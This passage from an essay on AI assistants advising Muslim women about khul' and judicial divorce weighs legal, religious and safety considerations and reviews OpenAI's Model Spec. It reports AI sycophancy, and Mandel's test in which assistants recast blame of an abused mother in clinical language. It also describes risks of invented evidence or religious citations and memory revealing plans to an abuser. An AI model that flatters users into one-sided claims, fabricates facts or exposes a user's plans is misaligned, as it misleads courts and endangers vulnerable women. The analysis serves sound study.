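Most Muslim-majority states have joined the UN Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which requires equal rights in marriage and at its end. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty explained the financial implications in General Recommendation No. 29 (2013). It asked states to abolish any required payment for a divorce that does not apply equally to husbands and wives, and to stop husbands from using rules about fault to escape what they owe. It also asked states to provide free legal aid so that no woman has to give up her economic rights to get a divorce, as a wife is asked to do in khul'.

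An assistant that explains only the local rules could leave a wife thinking that nobody disputes them. If she knows that lawyers and scholars are challenging a rule, she may decide to appeal, or to protect her daughter with a better marriage contract.

Egypt made a serious case for the existing rules when it entered a reservation to the treaty's article on marriage. It argued that the spouses' rights balance each other because the husband pays the mahr and supports his wife, while she keeps her own property. On this view, she therefore needs a judge's ruling to divorce and he does not. A defender of khul' could add that both spouses pay to leave, since a husband who pronounces talaq owes the deferred mahr and often mut'a.

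There are practical objections too. A judge in Giza will not apply a UN committee's recommendation, and a woman asking about a hospital report has not asked for a critique of her country's law. If she is devout, she may stop trusting an assistant that seems to be attacking her religion. If her husband reads the chat, he can tell her family that a foreign company is turning her against Islam.

But much of the criticism comes from Muslims who argue from Islamic sources. In *Gender Inequality in Khulʿ and Judicial Divorce*, Nurfatia and Fithriyyah examine Indonesian law and distinguish the Qur'an's ethical principles from *fiqh*, the rules jurists worked out in particular societies. They accept that it can be fair for a wife to return her mahr if she leaves a husband who has done nothing wrong. If he was violent or abandoned her, however, the payment can "shift the cost of marital harm onto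 the injured party". They want judges to consider why the marriage failed and to interpret the payment in light of *ma'ruf* (decent, accepted conduct) and *ihsan* (doing good).

They rely on verse 2:229, and a traditional jurist could reply that it allows compensation, so the payment is not just a human addition. Their argument still holds, because they would keep the payment but make it depend on the facts. They worked from texts and earlier scholarship, so they can't show how often Indonesian courts make an injured wife pay, but they do show that a Muslim can criticise the rule without rejecting Islamic law.

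Their reasoning also weakens Egypt's defence. If Samar chooses khul' because she can't prove that her husband beats her, she gives up the payments that were supposed to balance his easier access to divorce, so the arrangement fails by its own standard.

An assistant should therefore mention the inequality when it affects what a wife can do or how she understands her situation. It should give the practical answer first and attribute any criticism to whoever makes it. A woman who learns that khul' will cost her the mahr may think the court has found her at fault, and the assistant can correct that in one sentence. It doesn't need to bring up CEDAW when a woman asks where to find the settlement office. If a woman asks whether the law is fair, it should give her the arguments on both sides, including the argument from balance.

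### Religious questions

A woman who has obtained khul' in court may ask whether she is also divorced in the eyes of God. Jurists disagree about whether khul' requires the husband's consent, so an assistant that simply tells her yes is taking a side.

Muslims traditionally take such questions to a trained scholar, who issues a *fatwa*. Atif and colleagues distinguish fatwas, which respond to a particular situation, from rulings, which are the established positions of a school, and they tested AI models only on rulings. They quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge.

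Sending every religious question to a scholar has its own dangers. The only scholar a wife can reach may be a friend of her husband's who tells her to be patient, and she may have to explain to her family why she wants to see a scholar. The law itself contains religious choices, so an assistant that refused to discuss religion could not explain where Egypt's rules on harm and proof come from.

The assistant should report what scholars have said without telling the woman which of them is right. It can explain that an Egyptian court will treat her as divorced without her husband's consent, and that some scholars, including Usmani, require his consent while others do not. She can then look for a scholar she trusts and will know what to ask. If she says she follows the Hanafi school and wants its position, the assistant can give it, because she has chosen the school herself.

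An assistant can also correct mistakes about what jurists have written. Suppose a woman's brother tells her that Islam requires her to put up with beatings. The assistant can answer that all four Sunni schools condemn a husband who mistreats his wife. It should not support this with a verse or a saying of the Prophet that it hasn't checked, because models sometimes invent them.

### The husband's side

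A wife can describe her husband to an assistant for hours while he has no chance to respond. Some of what she writes may end up in a petition that costs him money and damages his reputation. Pakistan's Supreme Court considered this risk when it refused to accept an accusation of cruelty on assertion alone.

AI assistants also tend to agree with the user (sycophancy). Mandel's *AI Can Make Mother-Blaming Sound Professional* cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models affirm users' actions 50 percent more than humans do, even when users mention manipulation or deception. It also cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who found more sycophancy when users made a claim than when they asked a question, and more still when the claim was certain or in the first person. Sycophancy was also greater on relationship topics, including violence between partners, than on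 medical ones. "My husband is cruel to me" is a certain, first-person claim about a relationship, so an assistant may agree with it too readily, whether or not it is true.

The same habit can hurt a woman when somebody else is using the assistant. Mandel, whose institute trains professionals who deal with domestic abuse, posed as a child protection investigator and told three AI tools that a mother was endangering her children by staying with an abusive boyfriend. A widely used search assistant reworded his criticism of her in clinical language and offered to draft a "short, neutral narrative" for the case file. A popular general assistant warned him that leaving is often the most dangerous time, but when he pressed, it too listed the mother's likely weaknesses. Only the third tool, built by Mandel's own institute, turned the conversation to the boyfriend's behaviour. One conversation with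 each tool is weak evidence, especially from someone with a product to promote. Still, a husband could tell an assistant that his wife left home for no reason and get an equally polished obedience claim.

Concern for the absent husband can easily turn into disbelief of the wife. She may already have failed to convince a police officer and her own parents, and if an assistant keeps reminding her that there are two sides to every story, she will have to convince it too. Her husband can bring a lawyer and witnesses to court. An assistant should help her put her case as strongly as the facts allow, much as a lawyer would.

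This objection is right about advocacy, but it doesn't justify making things up. An assistant can draft a petition that presents only the woman's side without first deciding whether she is telling the truth, as long as every fact comes from her and she hasn't asked it to invent any.

For the 2 May entry in the incident log above, the assistant can write, "On 2 May he pushed me into a table. An hour later my sister saw me crying." It should not write that he "threw" her or that she was injured. If the woman asks for stronger wording, the assistant can ask what he said, whether he had done it before and what happened next. If she has nothing to add, it should leave the wording as it is and ask whether another ground, such as non-payment or discord, fits the facts better.

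The law creates some of the temptation to invent evidence, as with the invented assaults Al-Sharmani describes. A woman whose husband beats her only when nobody is watching might think that one invented witness makes up for an unfair rule. But a judge who catches the lie may stop believing the rest of her account, and an assistant willing to invent evidence for her would also do so for a woman whose husband had never touched her.

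Sycophancy fell sharply in the AI Security Institute's study when the model turned the user's claim into a question before answering. An assistant could likewise turn "he is cruel to me" into questions about what he did, when he did it and who else knows. This is fairer to the husband and prepares the wife for court, where a judge will ask her the same questions.

### What developers have published

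OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

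#### Legal advice

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists as a developer-level rule. Giving regulated advice normally requires a professional licence, such as a lawyer's. Under this rule, an assistant could explain what khul' costs, but telling Samar to file for it would come closer to a lawyer's job. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, so the wording may have changed.

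The rule on legal advice is sensible if it makes an assistant admit what it doesn't know about a woman's case, but harmful if the assistant just recites both routes to divorce and sends a woman with no money to a lawyer. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but lower on regulated advice. That model is now old, and the audit measured whether models followed the rules, not whether their legal help was useful.

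The authority levels in OpenAI's Model Spec could help here. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level, and that the higher one prevails if they conflict. Developers who build services on OpenAI's models can therefore adjust some rules that users can't. For example, a women's legal aid group could limit its assistant to Egyptian law and have its own lawyers check the advice.

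#### Local norms

OpenAI's description of care includes following "relevant social and professional norms". Depending on which norms count as relevant, this could mean addressing a wife politely and respecting her religion, but it could also lead an assistant to repeat a local belief that a good wife is patient.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the Spec's rule on objectivity allows users to ask explicitly for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. This offers some protection, since an assistant should not assume that a woman who writes in Arabic wants a conservative answer or that one who writes in English wants a feminist one.

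The assistant may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but the decision is hers. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If Samar asks for a khul' petition, the assistant should check that she knows about the deferred mahr and then help her write it. A wife who wants to leave sooner by giving up money she badly needs is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about such cases.

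OpenAI had already revised the Spec in August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both are directly relevant when a wife believes that her husband has to agree to khul'.

#### Users at risk

OpenAI describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. In its guidance on context, it also tells models to use memory proportionately and to respect users' privacy and control. Applying these general principles takes some thought when a woman's husband reads her phone.

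When a woman's conversation with an assistant involves abuse, the assistant should not mention anything from it in a later conversation unless she does first. Infobae gives OpenAI's example of a person comparing job offers. The model may use something the person said earlier, such as a wish for predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible so that the person can correct it. This is good practice for job offers, but if a wife asks about train times and the assistant replies, "Since you are planning to leave your husband", it reveals her plan to him if he sees the screen.

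OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), so a woman can't rely on an assistant to follow these rules just because the company has published them.

### Three requests

If a wife asks for help writing what her sister should say, the assistant should not write the testimony, because that would be coaching. It can instead offer open questions for the sister to answer. Refusing with a lecture about perjury would be a poor response, since many people don't know that preparing a witness has limits. If the wife adds that her sister saw only the bruises but should mention the punch, the assistant has to say no. It can then explain the value of an honest account of the bruises as evidence.

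**"My husband reads this phone."** Her safety matters much more here than the four arguments. The assistant should keep its reply short and not repeat anything she said earlier, because he may see it. It also can't be sure that she is the one typing. It should not ask for details, and should suggest talking to someone she trusts in person or using a device he can't open. If she is in immediate danger, it should give her the emergency number for her country. If it tells her to delete the conversation, it should also mention that he might notice.

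Some women have no other phone. If a woman understands the risk and still wants to know how divorce works, the assistant should respect her decision and answer in general terms.

**"Which route should I take?"** The answer depends first on the country and then, in Egypt, on her witnesses and her marriage contract. An assistant that picks a route without asking about these things is guessing. It can say which route looks better under which conditions, since only listing the options would leave the hardest part to her.

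Suppose Samar writes that she lives in Egypt with her small daughter, that her husband beats her, and that she has a hospital report and one neighbour who saw a beating. A good reply could read as follows, with the reason for each sentence beside it:

| Reply | Reason |
|---|---|
| If anyone else can open this phone, it is safer to continue on a device they can't reach. | The rest of the reply could put her in danger if he found it. |
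| In Egypt you can ask for a divorce for harm, which lets you keep your mahr and claim what he owes you, or for khul', which needs no proof of harm but means returning the mahr you received and giving up your other financial rights from the marriage. | She can't choose until she knows that both routes exist and what each one costs. |
| Khul' does not cost you custody or your daughter's maintenance. | He may threaten her with losing both. |
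| Courts have traditionally asked for two men, or one man and two women, to confirm the harm, so your neighbour and the hospital report may not be enough. | The judge may apply this rule, and the wording makes clear that it belongs to the courts. |
| Did anybody else see him hit you, or hear him insult or threaten you? | Another witness could change the advice, and an open question doesn't suggest an answer. |
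| If so, it may be worth claiming harm first, because you could still ask for khul' if you lost; if not, khul' is more likely to end the marriage, and you should check the mahr in your contract before you decide. | She gets a recommendation that depends on facts only she knows, and the decision stays with her. |
| Choosing khul' would not mean that you were to blame, and some Muslim scholars question whether a wife should have to pay when her husband has harmed her. | She might otherwise take the payment as a judgment on her conduct. The criticism comes from within her own tradition. |
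| The court does not need your husband's consent to khul', but some scholars believe that it is required, so speak to one you trust if this matters to you. | This states the law and reports the religious dispute without settling it. |
| Your husband will probably find out when he gets the settlement office's summons, so plan where you and your daughter will be before anyone sends it. | The summons is a foreseeable danger, and she may be able to control when it goes out. |
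| Parliament has been considering a new family law, so ask a lawyer or a women's legal aid group to confirm all this before you file. | The rules may have changed, and someone who can read her documents should check the advice. |
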